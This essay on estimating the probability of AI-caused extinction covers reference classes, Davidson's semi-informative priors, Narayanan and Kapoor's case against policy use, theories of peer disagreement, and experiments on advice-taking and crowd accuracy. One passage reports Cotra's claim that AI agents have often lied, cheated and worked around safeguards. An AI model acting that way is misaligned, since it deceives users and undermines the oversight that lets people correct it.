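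I think each is right about the weakness of the other's approach. As Yudkowsky says, results from the homework experiments and the tests on building projects do not carry over to a single unprecedented event. But causal reasoning about such events has no better record, and its estimates are not always loose. For example, Shendruk lists Yudkowsky's probability of doom as above 95%.

Some of the difficulty comes from the term "outside view" itself. In 2019 Kokotajlo urged people to use the outside view more, but by the time he wrote *Taboo "Outside View"* (2021) he had changed his mind about the term. He lists the things he had heard people call the outside view, including extrapolating trends, deferring to experts, correcting for bias by feel, and distrusting anything that sounds like science fiction. One well-known model of AI progress appears on both his outside-view list and his inside-view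 list. He guesses that only about 20% of uses involve a reference class, and he worries that people trust the other methods because reference classes have a good reputation. He would rather people said "reference class", "analogy" or "intuition", whichever they mean.

One reviewer objected that people also misuse the word "truth", and nobody proposes to give it up. Another reader kept using both terms to distinguish arguments based on patterns from arguments about mechanisms. That distinction seems reasonable, but it does not remove Kokotajlo's worry that "on the outside view, 1%" could refer to either a count of cases or a gut feeling, which a listener should weigh very differently.

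### Mixing several classes

Muehlhauser responds to reference class tennis by speaking of "an outside view" rather than "the outside view" and combining several. *Combining forecasts* shows how this works for a bestseller list. The broadest class of earlier books has the most data but is least like the book in question, and only one or two books match it closely. The forecaster scores each class out of ten for size and similarity, then takes a weighted average.

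For extinction, the average depends almost entirely on the weight given to the class with the highest estimate. Say a forecaster gives 60% weight to the long human record (0.025%), 30% to displaced vertebrates (1.1%) and 10% to the record since 1945 (47%). Her average is about 5%, and nearly all of it comes from the last class. If she moves nine of those ten points to the vertebrates, the average falls to 0.9%. She can't learn from repeated forecasts which weights work, as someone who forecasts bestsellers every week can, so averaging mostly moves the guesswork from the choice of class to the choice of weights. It does at least make the guesswork visible and prevent anyone from treating a single class as conclusive.

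### Semi-informative priors

Davidson, writing for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, tried to correct Laplace's rule. He asked when researchers would develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human and as cheaply. Applied to the 64 years from 1956 to 2020, Laplace's rule gives a 20% chance of AGI by 2036. He thinks this is too high, because the rule also implies that researchers had a 50% chance of success in their first year.

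He replaces the 50% with a starting chance chosen by the forecaster. If that chance is 1 in X, his preferred version gives the probability of success within the next m trials as

m ÷ (n + m + X − 1)

Laplace's rule is the case where X is 2. For one-year trials, Davidson's central choice is 1 in 300, which gives a probability of AGI by 2036 of 16 ÷ (64 + 16 + 299), or about 4%. Without the 64 failures it would have been about 5%, which is why he regards them as weak evidence. Someone who initially thought AGI would probably take centuries learns little from a few decades without success.

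The forecaster must also decide when serious work began and what counts as a trial. If a trial is a fixed percentage increase in computing power instead of a year, Davidson's central estimate rises from 4% to 15%, because he expected computing power to grow quickly. He combined several versions to reach 8%, with a plausible range of 1% to 18%. These figures are from 2021, and he deliberately excluded any evidence about how close researchers were to success.

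A reader of *Grokking Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a summary of Davidson's work, called the method useless because AI research has no clear "first trial". Davidson's defence is that the trials need not be real. He uses them to spread probability over how much effort AGI might take, and he thinks other methods would give similar results from similar inputs. I find this convincing. His starting probability is harder to defend, because he bases it partly on reference classes, such as ambitious technologies that a scientific field is explicitly trying to build. His estimate therefore still depends on the choice of class, though that choice is less likely to produce absurd answers.

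The same repair works on the extinction example. Keeping 1945 as the start but replacing the 50% chance of extinction in the first year with a more sensible 1 in 1,000 lowers the chance of extinction by 2100 from an absurd 47% to 6.4%. A starting chance of 1 in 10,000 gives 0.7%, and 1 in 100,000 gives 0.07%. But the 81 years of survival now have hardly any influence, so the answer is roughly the starting guess multiplied by the 74 years left until 2100. Davidson could look at other technologies to choose his starting chance, but there are no comparable cases for extinction from new technology.

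### Whether governments should use the numbers

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024) conclude that governments should set such numbers aside. They say that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways: by counting similar cases, by reasoning from a reliable theory, or by personal judgment. Car insurers count similar cases, and their estimates might vary by 20% depending on the data they use. Astronomers combine the first two methods for asteroids, using thousands of small impacts and some physics to estimate the frequency of large ones. Human extinction caused by AI has neither a record nor a theory of that quality, so forecasters have to rely on personal judgment. In the XPT, people's judgments differed by a factor of a hundred or more.

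They argue that a good track record can't make up for a missing explanation here, because no one could tell from it whether a forecaster exaggerates tiny risks. Suppose forecaster F always reports the true probability, and forecaster G does too, except that G reports 1% whenever the true probability is lower. By their calculation, F would need about a trillion forecasts to show a reliably better Brier score than G.

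This goes too far. The trillion figure assumes that F and G answer different questions. If they answer the same ones, luck affects both in much the same way, and tens of thousands of questions are enough. A direct check needs even fewer. If 300 unrelated events each had a 1% chance, at least one would happen 95% of the time. If someone gives 1% to 300 one-in-a-million events, almost certainly none will happen, which is strong evidence that the estimates were too high. Researchers can therefore detect exaggeration wherever they have hundreds of rare events to check. They still can't show that a person who is accurate about floods and bank failures is also accurate about AI, so the objection about scoring comes down to the reference class problem.

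Narayanan and Kapoor are largely right about that problem. They concede that no event has a single correct class and that the difference is one of degree, but that difference is enormous. The five classes above give estimates from less than 0.1% to 100%, and the data provide no basis for choosing among them. Anyone who quotes 3% or 0.38% lacks the kind of support that an insurer has.

Their policy conclusion needs a further premise, that a state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They infer that the burden of proof falls on anyone who wants to restrict AI development. A reader can accept everything they say about forecasting without accepting this principle about government. One commenter on their essay asked how they can be confident that restrictions are "likely to increase" the risk if nobody can estimate it. They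 recommend policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and the commenter asked why the policies shouldn't also have to work if it is high. I don't see a good answer to this in the essay. Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, also defends the use of such probabilities in policy, though she works for Metaculus and so has an interest in the matter.

Ajeya Cotra, who researches AI risk, is far more worried about it than Narayanan and Kapoor but has some sympathy with them. In *Science and speculation*, Cotra (2026) compares science to a court that refuses to hear rumours, even accurate ones. Such rules make science slow. Svante Arrhenius estimated the warming effect of carbon dioxide in 1896, about eighty years before scientists came close to a consensus. But she would keep the rules because she expects that governments with looser standards would be more likely to ban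 vaccines than to regulate AI well.

She thinks there is a serious chance that applying these cautious norms to AI will get people killed, because the technology changes faster than researchers can study it. METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, ran a randomised trial in which early-2025 AI tools seemed to slow experienced programmers down. When it tried to test late-2025 tools, the experiment failed because participants dropped out or switched tasks rather than risk having to work without AI.

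Arrhenius is a weaker precedent than he seems, because Cotra chose him knowing that he was right, and plenty of speculation from the 1890s was wrong. He also reasoned from the physics of gases, so his method was closer to the astronomers' than to that of anyone forecasting AI extinction. Cotra's argument about speed doesn't depend on him, though. Waiting for good evidence is a sound policy only if the evidence arrives before the harm, and Narayanan and Kapoor do not show that it will.

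Cotra hopes that research can still produce a consensus in time. She says there are already thousands of public examples of AI agents lying, cheating and working around safeguards. Such incidents are common enough to have base rates, and forecasters can check their predictions of them within months. They would still need a causal argument to get from those base rates to a probability of extinction, since nobody has a record of how often such incidents lead to it.

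## How far should a forecaster move toward someone who disagrees?

A forecaster who can't settle on a reference class can still look at what other informed people think. In *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence* (2011), the philosopher Thomas Kelly compares their opinions to litmus paper. A chemist takes red paper as a sign of acid because the paper rarely turns red in anything else. Similarly, if it rains on 80% of the days for which a weather forecaster predicts rain, her prediction is evidence of rain.

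Another person's forecast of rain is evidence, and its strength depends on how much more often she predicts rain before wet days than before dry ones. If she is repeating the newspaper forecast you read at breakfast, she gives you no new reason to take an umbrella, however good the newspaper is. So before you move toward her estimate, you need some idea of how reliable she is and what she knows that you don't.

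### Two estimates of 5%

Suppose 1% of bridges of a certain age have a hidden crack. Two inspectors examine one of these bridges, and each estimates a 5% chance of a crack. If both correctly read the same ultrasound scan, they should stay at 5% after comparing notes.

But suppose one inspector used the scan while the other measured how far the bridge sagged under a lorry, and the two methods go wrong for unrelated reasons. Each inspector has found something that raises the odds of a crack from 1 to 99 to 1 to 19, a factor of about 5.2. Together, the two findings raise the odds by that factor twice:

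(1 ÷ 99) × 5.2 × 5.2 = 0.27

Odds of 0.27 to 1 are a probability of about 21.5%, so two people who agree on 5% should both end up far above it. Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues (2016), in *Updating on the Credences of Others*, call this effect synergy. (A credence is a degree of belief.) Their rule for people who start from the same probability is

combined odds = one person's odds × the other's odds ÷ shared starting odds

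The division prevents them from counting the starting point twice. The simplest version of the rule omits the division, which amounts to assuming that everyone started at 50%. For rare events, the result would be very inaccurate. The two estimates of 5% would combine to 0.3%, because the rule would treat each as strong evidence against a crack.

Most real cases fall between shared and independent evidence. Easwaran and colleagues suggest giving partly dependent opinions less than full weight. If the second inspector's finding gets half weight, the answer is about 11%.

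The inspectors' evidence bears directly on whether the bridge already has a crack, but evidence about AI bears mostly on how dangerous the technology is, and even a dangerous technology might not kill everyone. Suppose two forecasters agree that AI is either harmless or carries a 10% risk of extinction, and at first they give the dangerous case a probability of 10%. Their overall estimate of the risk of extinction is then 1%. Each finds independent evidence that raises the probability of the dangerous case to 50%, so each now estimates the overall risk at 5%. Together they should put the dangerous case at 90%, which makes the risk of extinction 9%, instead of the 21.5% they would get by treating their evidence as bearing directly on extinction. However many people join them with similar evidence, their estimate should never go above 10%.

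### Aumann's theorem

In 1976 the game theorist Robert Aumann proved that ideally rational people cannot "agree to disagree" if they start from the same probabilities (a common prior) and their current estimates are common knowledge. Common knowledge means that each knows the other's estimate, each knows that the other knows it, and so on without end. Their estimates must then be equal, even if they have seen entirely different evidence and never reveal it. Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson, in an essay excerpted by Econlib (2015), explain that an opinion is "a powerful summary of everything that person knows".

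The proof rests on a simple fact about averages. If girls make up 40% of every class in a school, they make up 40% of the school. If every pupil also takes a bus, girls can't be half the pupils on every bus, because they would then make up half of the school.

In the theorem, the pupils are possible states of the world, and the girls are the states in which the event happens. One person's evidence sorts the states into classes, and the other's sorts them into buses. Each person knows only which of their own groups contains the true state. When the estimates are common knowledge, there is a set of states, corresponding to the school, in which the first person would give the same estimate whichever class she was in, and the second would give the same estimate whichever bus he was on. Each estimate must therefore equal the probability of the event across the whole set. Since the two people started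 from the same probabilities, their estimates must be equal.

In *We Can't Disagree Forever*, Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (1982) studied how people could reach this point by announcing their estimates in turn. Suppose someone draws a card numbered from 1 to 9, and Ruth and Ian have to estimate the chance that it is a 3 or a 4. Ruth learns whether the card is in 1–3, 4–6 or 7–9. Ian learns whether it is in 1–4, in 5–8, or is the 9. Each knows how the other's groups are divided. The card is a 1.

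1. Ruth knows that the card is 1, 2 or 3, so she says one third.
2. Ian can infer from this only that the card is below 7, which he already knew. He says one half.
3. Ruth can infer that the card is 4 or lower, which she already knew. She repeats one third.
4. Ian now changes his answer to one third. If the card had been a 4, Ruth would have worked that out from his first answer and said 100%, so he can rule it out.

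Ian learns something when Ruth does not change her mind. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis show that two people can repeat the same conflicting estimates for any number of rounds before they suddenly agree, so a long stalemate does not by itself prove that anyone is irrational.

People can also agree without having used all their evidence. Suppose two coins are tossed, Ruth and Ian each see a different one, and the question is whether the coins match. Both say 50% and can learn nothing more from each other's numbers, though they could settle the question by saying what they saw. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis found that such cases are rare, because different evidence usually leads to at least slightly different estimates, so others can infer the evidence from an exact estimate. But forecasters round their estimates, and many different bodies of evidence could lead to "about 3%", which is a good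 reason to ask for the arguments as well as the number.

All of the theorem's main assumptions fail in practice. People begin from different probabilities, for example because one uses the record since 1945 and another uses the record of the whole species. If two forecasters disagree only because one started at 0.1% and the other at 10%, hearing each other's estimates gives them no new evidence about AI. Their estimates are also rarely common knowledge, since someone who reads a colleague's forecast in a report usually can't tell whether the colleague has read hers. Finally, people make mistakes, whereas Ian could rule out the 4 only because he trusted Ruth to reason perfectly.

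### Equal weight

Philosophers have concentrated on mistakes in reasoning. They usually ask about epistemic peers, people you consider as likely as you are to be right about the matter. In *Reflection and Disagreement*, Elga (2007) argues that you should give a peer's conclusion the same weight as your own. If you and an equally sharp-eyed friend watch a close horse race and disagree about which horse won, Elga thinks you should consider each of you equally likely to be right.

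To see why, suppose you were instead 70% confident in your own judgment whenever the two of you disagreed. After a hundred disagreements you would believe you had been right about seventy times and she about thirty. You would have convinced yourself you were the better judge without checking the result of a single race, which is absurd.

Elga's rule is to rely on how likely you thought you were to be right, before working through the question, if a disagreement like this one arose. That expectation takes into account the circumstances of the disagreement but not your own reasoning about the disputed question. In an example from David Christensen, another defender of this approach, you and a friend work out your shares of a modest restaurant bill, and you get $28 while your friend gets $280. Before doing the sum, you would have expected to be right in a disagreement where your friend's answer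 struck you as insane, so Elga's rule does not require you to meet halfway.

Elga argues that the rule does not require us to give up most of our opinions, even though thoughtful people disagree about nearly everything interesting, because we rarely count our opponents on such subjects as peers. In his example, Ann and Beth disagree about abortion and also about souls, rights and the treatment of dying infants. Ann thinks Beth is wrong about most of the related questions, so she has no reason to expect Beth to be right about abortion.

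Participants in the XPT could say something similar. Someone who thinks her opponents are wrong about how fast AI will improve, or whether it would pursue its own goals, has some reason to discount their estimates of extinction risk. But Ann and Beth disagree so deeply that, once Ann sets aside everything in dispute, she has no basis for judging Beth. The XPT participants could still judge each other by the superforecasters' track records and the experts' knowledge, so each group had some independent reason to take the other seriously. Elga thinks that people should defer to others much more than they usually do.

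Weatherson (2013) argues in *Disagreements, Philosophical and Otherwise* that because many philosophers reject the equal weight view, anyone who accepts it ought to become less confident in it.

### The quality of the reasoning

Kelly objects that equal weight makes the original evidence irrelevant once people have compared opinions. Suppose the evidence supports a probability of 20%. You judge it correctly and say 20%, while a peer misjudges it and says 80%. If you split the difference, you both move 30 points to 50%, although only one of you made a mistake. Or suppose the evidence supports 30%, but you say 70% and your peer says 90%. You would both settle on 80%, and your confidence would count as reasonable merely because you had both erred in the same direction.

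Kelly thinks a reasonable estimate depends on both the original evidence and people's opinions of it. Someone who has judged the evidence well should usually move less than someone who has judged it badly, but should still move. In his example, a mathematician proves a famous conjecture and shows the proof to her colleagues one by one, and they all reject it. Her proof is sound, but she should become less sure of it because she knows that she sometimes makes mistakes and can't be certain she hasn't made one here. Kelly had given other people's opinions less weight in a 2005 paper.

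This is an attractive account of what makes an estimate reasonable, but it is hard to follow as advice. The person who has misjudged the evidence usually feels just as confident as the person who hasn't, so telling both that the better reasoner should move less will probably leave both where they are. Kelly answers Elga's hundred disagreements by saying he never recommended favouring yourself by a fixed amount each time, but this doesn't help a forecaster work out how much to favour herself in a particular disagreement. The practical lesson is to look at the evidence again before averaging any estimates.

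Kelly is also right that "numbers mean little in the absence of independence". He quotes the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who noticed that Oxford-trained philosophers of his generation nearly all accepted a certain distinction between kinds of truth, while those trained at Harvard mostly rejected it. Most had presumably picked up their view from their teachers, so a hundred more Oxford philosophers would have added little evidence for the distinction. The same applies to AI researchers who learned their arguments from the same few writers, and to superforecasters who begin from the same base rate.

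Easwaran and colleagues treat peers equally but reject averaging. If you and your friend are each 80% sure that Horse A won, averaging leaves you both at 80%. Their simplest rule gives 94%, which makes sense for a race in which each horse began with an even chance. Christensen agrees that people should sometimes become more confident. In his example, a doctor who is 97% sure of a dose should become surer on hearing that an equally qualified colleague, working independently, is 96% sure.

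Even when two people share all their evidence, learning that they agree can make them slightly more confident, because each checks the other's reading of it. Easwaran and colleagues consider two meteorologists with the same data who both say 55%. Each thinks the data support either 60% or 40%, and is 75% confident that 60% is the correct reading. Learning that they agree should move both to about 58%. The inspectors who read the same scan should stay at exactly 5% only if neither had any doubt about how to read it.

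### Experts and rival experts

When the other person is clearly better placed, you may adopt her estimate. Elga distinguishes two advantages she might have, more information and better judgment. If you have secretly seeded the clouds and a forecaster who doesn't know this gives a 5% chance of rain, you should adopt the probability she would give if she knew. Even so, he thinks complete deference is rarely appropriate, because some predictions, such as a rain of eggplants, would convince you that the forecaster had gone mad.

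Deferring to several experts is different from averaging their forecasts. Easwaran and colleagues imagine three people who all start with a forecast of 70%. Two of them then collect separate evidence, while the third collects none. If both move to 80%, the third should move to about 87%, higher than either of their forecasts.

Elga's distinction also shows why the XPT is hard to interpret. The domain experts arguably have better information, and the superforecasters better judgment. The ideal adviser would be a superforecaster who knew everything the experts know. The tournament came close to creating such advisers by having the groups exchange arguments, yet the superforecasters hardly changed their forecasts. The experts' extra information may be weak evidence of extinction. Alternatively, the superforecasters may never have properly absorbed it, or their judgment may not extend to questions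 like this.

*Updating on the evidence of others* (2024) shows that laypeople can sometimes resolve a disagreement between experts by multiplying odds, without hearing either side's evidence. To do this for the XPT, a layperson would need to know the two groups' starting odds and how much evidence they shared, and neither is easy to find out.

### The argument over modesty

Gregory Lewis, who works on biological risks, defends a very strong form of deference called epistemic modesty. He thinks that in nearly all cases your estimate should follow the balance of opinion among your peers and people who know more than you, with your own opinion counting for no more than one peer's.

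Lewis asks us to imagine Adam and Beatrice, two equally good judges who have shared all their arguments about whether a tree is an oak. Adam still says 80% and Beatrice 40%. A bystander who knows nothing about trees would say 60%, and over thousands of such disputes he would be more accurate than someone who always sided with one of them. Lewis thinks Adam and Beatrice should also say 60%, since neither has reason to favour a judgement just because it is their own.

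This is a strong argument when people have already shared their evidence. But Lewis also thinks they should meet in the middle when they have shared only their estimates, and the example of the two bridge inspectors shows that this can be badly wrong.

Eliezer Yudkowsky argues against modesty in his book *Inadequate Equilibria*. He says that institutions can go wrong in predictable ways when the people who run them gain nothing from being right, and that an outsider can sometimes see this. His best-known example is the Bank of Japan, which he thought was creating too little money. The bank changed course in 2013, and he believes the economy improved as a result. He also suspects that modesty is popular partly because of self-doubt and worries about social status, though he offers this only after arguing against the idea itself. Yudkowsky's target is wider than Lewis's position, as a reader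 pointed out when Lewis posted his essay under the name Thrasymachus.

Lewis replies that a story about how experts might fail does not show that you would do better, since you may have the same biases and less knowledge. He thinks even the most successful contrarians are wrong more often than right. Yudkowsky's Bank of Japan case is a weak counterexample, because some economists had also been criticising the bank's policy, so he was choosing between experts more than defying them. It is also a single case, and he picked it knowing how it turned out.

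A more serious problem for modesty is how to choose the experts. In the early 1940s, specialists in explosives would probably have dismissed the idea of a bomb thousands of times more powerful than any they had seen, while the physicists of the Manhattan Project knew better. Lewis concedes that picking the right group can require knowing a good deal about the subject. For AI, someone could defer to the engineers who build the systems, to researchers who study their risks, or to superforecasters. Choosing among these groups is another reference class problem, with people instead of past cases. Lewis recommends having little confidence in any answer when the experts disagree and nobody can tell which group is better.

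### Impressions and considered views

If everyone deferred, nobody would discover anything new, and the consensus would become less informative. Lewis proposes keeping two estimates. Your impression is what you would think from the evidence and arguments alone. Your all-things-considered view also accounts for what other people think. You can spend years developing an unusual theory because it seems right to you, while admitting that the people who reject it are more likely to be correct.

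Keeping impressions separate from all-things-considered views also prevents double counting. Suppose three peers have impressions of 10%, 1% and 1%, which average 4%. If the second person hears the first, moves to 5.5%, and reports only that, the third person averages 10%, 5.5% and 1%, and gets 5.5%. The first person's impression has then counted one and a half times, and the second person's only half. In a larger group, this can produce a consensus that few members would have reached alone. People can avoid this by telling each other their impressions and acting on their all-things-considered views.

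### Scott Alexander's update

In *The Extinction Tournament* (2023), the blogger Scott Alexander describes how the XPT affected his estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction. He had put it at 33%, far above the 0.3% to 5% he took from the tournament. He usually allows himself to disagree with experts if they have bad incentives or a poor grasp of statistics, but he thought neither applied here. He also wishes moon-landing deniers would trust experts over their own reasoning, and he felt it would be hypocritical to exempt himself.

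He moved to 20–25%, which cut his odds by between a third and a half. To match the AI experts' 3%, he would have had to divide his odds by about sixteen.

If Alexander had given equal weight to himself, the median expert and the median superforecaster, his estimate would have been about 12%. If he had counted each of the 169 participants as a peer, his own opinion would hardly have mattered. Elga would allow him to discount participants who are wrong about related questions, and Alexander thinks many were. He relies on the account of Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster in the tournament who was more worried about AI than most. McCluskey reported that many of the others suspected recent progress was hype, and that one found it a great mystery how an AI could ever understand causality. Alexander had heard such arguments before and thought them poor.

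Kelly's position would also support a small move if Alexander is right about the arguments, but Alexander's evidence is weak. McCluskey dealt with only a small fraction of the participants. Alexander himself points out that most participants expected human-level AI by 2100 and disagreed mainly about what would happen after that, so a belief that AI is hype cannot explain most of the gap.

Under Easwaran and colleagues' rule, the answer depends almost entirely on the starting point. Suppose Alexander, the experts and the superforecasters all began at 1% and then found independent evidence. The experts' 3% is above 1%, so it would count as evidence for extinction and raise his estimate from 33% to about 60%. The superforecasters' 0.38% would then lower it to about 36%, slightly above his original estimate. If everyone had started at 10%, both groups' estimates would be evidence against extinction,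 and he would end up at about 0.5%. The assumption of independence is unrealistic, but the example shows that he can't tell which way the tournament should move him without first choosing a base rate.

Lewis would have Alexander keep 33% as his impression and adopt an all-things-considered view much closer to the tournament's. Alexander considers a similar compromise, in which he would act on the experts' view but keep his own estimate so that other people don't count the experts' view twice. He settles instead on a blend of the two, and says that 20–25% was as low as his intuition would go. That limit on his intuition isn't evidence about AI. The 33% is the better figure to combine with the tournament's, because the lower one already includes the tournament.

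## When does using other people's forecasts improve accuracy?

Psychologists can test how far people should move toward each other by asking questions with known answers. In the usual experiment, someone makes an estimate, sees another person's estimate, and then answers again. The weight of advice is the share of the distance that she moves:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

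Yaniv (2004), in *Receiving Other People's Advice*, asked 30 undergraduates for the dates of 15 historical events. In his sample question, a student guesses that the Suez Canal opened in 1905 and then learns that an advisor said 1830. If she settles on 1890, she has moved 15 of the 75 years between the two guesses, so the weight she gave the advice is 0.2. The weight is 0 if she ignores the advice and 1 if she adopts it completely.

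The canal opened in 1869, so the student was 36 years too late and the advisor 39 years too early. The average of their guesses is mid-1867, less than two years off. Their guesses *bracket* the truth, meaning they fall on either side of it, so averaging them cancels most of the error.

Yaniv's students gave the advice an average weight of only 0.27. At that weight, the student in the example would answer about 1885, still 16 years late. Yaniv paid a bonus for accuracy. The advice came from other students, so the participants had no particular reason to think they knew more than their advisors. Even so, 28 of the 30 gave the advice an average weight below 0.5.

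### How people use advice

*Advice Taking in Decision Making* (Yaniv and Kleinberger, 2000) found that people discount both good and poor advice, and that advisors lose a good reputation more easily than they gain one. Across 129 datasets from such experiments, covering 17,296 people, participants gave advice an average weight of 0.39. The true figure is probably a little lower, because studies in which people ignored advice seem to be missing from the record.

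People gave a weight of about 0.48 to advisors whom the experimenters described as experts or otherwise reliable, 0.37 to advisors they knew nothing about, and 0.32 to advisors described as poor. The difference between the last two weights could be due to chance. The description of the advisor affected the weight more than the accuracy of the advice did.

People don't always give advice too little weight. When they knew nothing about the advisor, they gave the advice a weight of 0.35 on questions with a definite answer, such as the distance between two cities, but 0.55 on matters of opinion or great uncertainty, such as future share prices. Forecasts of extinction are more like the second kind of question, so the experiments don't imply that forecasters will stick to their first estimates.

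Yaniv thinks people favour their own estimates because they know their own reasons and can't see the advisor's. In his experiments, people who knew more about the subject discounted advice more. People also gave less weight to advice that was further from their own estimate. In *Using advice from multiple sources to revise and improve judgments*, participants saw two, four or eight opinions and also largely disregarded the distant ones. They still gained a good deal from the advice, though less than they could have. It makes sense to ignore a distant opinion if it is probably a blunder, like the $280 share of a modest restaurant bill. But a distant opinion from someone competent may be the one most likely to correct a large error.

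### Averaging and choosing

Many people pick either their own estimate or the advisor's, so an average weight of 0.3 or 0.4 on advice doesn't necessarily mean that everyone moves about a third of the way. *The Wisdom of Small Crowds* (Mannes, Soll and Larrick, 2012) describes an earlier experiment by Soll and Larrick in which people kept their own answer 36.1% of the time, switched to the advisor's 10.0% of the time, and took something close to the average only 17.5% of the time.

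Soll and Larrick worked out when choosing like this is a mistake. The answer depends on how much the two people differ in accuracy, how well you can tell which of them is better, and how much their errors overlap. Bednarik and Schultze (2015), in *The effectiveness of imperfect weighting in advice taking*, set out a simple case in which neither person tends to guess too high or too low and their errors are unrelated. They measure accuracy by *error variance*, which is the average squared error:

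error variance of the average = (your error variance + your advisor's) ÷ 4

If you and your advisor are equally accurate, averaging your forecasts halves the error variance. If your error variance is 1 and hers is 3, the average has an error variance of 1, the same as your forecast alone. Averaging is therefore more accurate than using the better forecast alone until the other forecast's error variance is three times as large, or its typical error about 1.7 times as large.

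That calculation assumes you know who is better. If you would identify the better person only 80% of the time, choosing one person is more accurate than averaging only when the worse person's error variance is more than 11 times the better person's. If you would be right 75% of the time or less, averaging is more accurate however unequal the two people are. But averaging helps less when their errors are correlated, because less of the error cancels. With a correlation of 0.5 and no doubt about who is better, choosing is more accurate once one error variance is about 1.7 times the other.

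Bednarik and Schultze add that a weighted average can beat both strategies. If your advisor's error variance is a third of yours, the best weight for her estimate is 75%. Weighting works well if you have a rough idea of the difference in ability, but a simple average is safer if the difference is small or you might badly misjudge it.

Even a good record can be a poor guide to who will forecast best. In January 2006, the Wall Street Journal named Sung Won Sohn the most accurate of about 50 economists over the previous six months. Over the next six, he ranked 34th for growth and 32nd for inflation. Mannes and colleagues recommend averaging the forecasts of the three to six people with the best records instead of relying on one person. They tested this on about 31,700 estimates from laboratory experiments and 28,000 forecasts that professional economists made between 1969 and 2009. The small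 groups' averages consistently beat the person with the best record and were at least as accurate as the whole panel's average. The method requires past forecasts on similar questions that have already been scored.

Many people underestimate how much averaging forecasts can reduce error. Mannes and colleagues told 96 adults about five forecasters who predict attendance at film screenings and miss by 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 people on average. Asked how far off the average of the five forecasts would be, 67 said 30. That is correct only if all five err in the same direction. If the forecasters are alternately too high and too low, the average misses by 6, which is less than the best forecaster's error of 10.

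### Teams in the forecasting tournaments

Forecasters of world events can also share news and argue with each other. In the first year of the Good Judgment Project, Mellers and colleagues randomly assigned 1,593 people to work alone, to work alone but see the spread of other people's forecasts, or to work in online teams of up to 25. Some people in each condition also took the project's short course in probability. The table gives average Brier scores, where lower is better, for questions that stayed open at least a month.

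| Arrangement | No training, first week | No training, last week | Probability training, first week | Probability training, last week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.40 | 0.29 |
| Alone, but shown others' forecasts | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.23 |
| Team | 0.42 | 0.22 | 0.35 | 0.19 |

Teams were the most accurate overall, followed by people who could see others' forecasts. Seeing those forecasts barely helped untrained people. It seems to have helped trained people more, perhaps because their training taught them to average several estimates. In the first week, untrained teams did no better than untrained people who could see the crowd's forecasts, but by the last week the teams were well ahead. This suggests that much of the benefit of teams came from news and arguments that members shared as events unfolded.

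Random assignment makes this good evidence that the team arrangement improved accuracy. Communication may not have been the only cause, because teams were also taught to explain their forecasts and criticise each other constructively. Team members also revised their forecasts more often, but they were still more accurate after the researchers adjusted for this. Team members who commented more tended to be more accurate, though the correlation was only about 0.2.

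Teamwork did not help with every question. One was whether a confrontation in the South or East China Sea would turn deadly by the end of 2011. The best forecasters began at about 20%, roughly the base rate, and lowered their estimates as weeks passed without incident. Then, on 11 December, a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams scored 1.44 on the question, worse than untrained people working alone, who scored 1.31. Unlikely events sometimes happen, so a single bad score doesn't prove that the reasoning was poor. But when team members agree on a low probability, they all score badly if the event happens.

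### Small, frequent revisions

Collaboration and how often people updated their forecasts were also among the main predictors of accuracy in *The psychology of intelligence analysis* (2015), which covers more than 150,000 forecasts by 743 people. *Small steps to accuracy* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2020) examined updating more closely, using over 400,000 forecasts on almost 500 questions from four years of the project. The most accurate forecasters made frequent, small updates, while the least accurate tended to make rare, large ones or repeat their first answer.

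Good forecasters have a mathematical reason to change their forecasts in small steps when news arrives gradually. Suppose a forecaster starts at 50% and updates correctly on the evidence until the question resolves at 0% or 100%. If each piece of news justifies a move of 10 percentage points, she will make 25 moves on average, because many of them will cancel out. She is probably overreacting if she repeatedly jumps by 40 points, and probably missing news if she never moves.

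People who updated often also knew more about the subjects and looked up more information, so frequent revision may partly be a sign of effort. Superforecasters averaged 7.8 forecasts per question in the second year, compared with 1.6 for members of ordinary teams. The project's randomised test of its training course provides better evidence. The researchers report in Scientific American that people who took the course were more accurate and revised in smaller, more frequent steps, but this way of revising may not be what made them more accurate.

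These results also cover all revisions, and forecasters probably made most of them in response to news rather than to someone else's forecast. So the results don't show that someone who disagrees with a well-informed colleague should revise their forecast only slightly.

### Social influence

Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) found that seeing other people's answers can undermine the wisdom of crowds. They asked 144 students in Zurich factual questions, such as the length of the Swiss border with Italy, and let them revise their answers over several rounds. Some students saw other people's answers between rounds. These students' answers moved closer together, but the group became hardly any more accurate, and the truth often ended up near the edge of the range of their answers or outside it. The students also became more confident.

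In *The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*, Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017) asked 1,360 people, in groups of 40, to estimate quantities such as the calories in a plate of food. In some groups, everyone had the same number of contacts and saw the average of those contacts' answers. In others, one central person saw everyone's answers and the rest saw only that person's. A control group saw nobody else's answers. Seeing other people's answers made the average estimate more accurate in the groups with equal contacts but less accurate in the groups with a central person.

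To illustrate both studies, suppose a jar holds 100 coins and three people guess 95, 130 and 150, an average of 125. Each person then sees the average of the other two guesses.

- If everyone moves halfway, the three guesses draw together but still average 125.
- If the person who said 95 moves only a tenth of the way while the others move halfway, the average falls to 119.
- If the other two see only the guess of 150 and everyone moves halfway, the average rises to about 131.

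In the second case the group's average has improved, as in Becker and colleagues' equal groups. But the lowest guess is now 99.5, so the true answer is almost outside the range, as Lorenz and Rauhut's team found. A group can therefore become more accurate while losing diversity. The average improves if people further from the truth move more than people closer to it. Becker and colleagues found that accurate people tended to move less, which fits Yaniv's finding that people who know more discount advice more.

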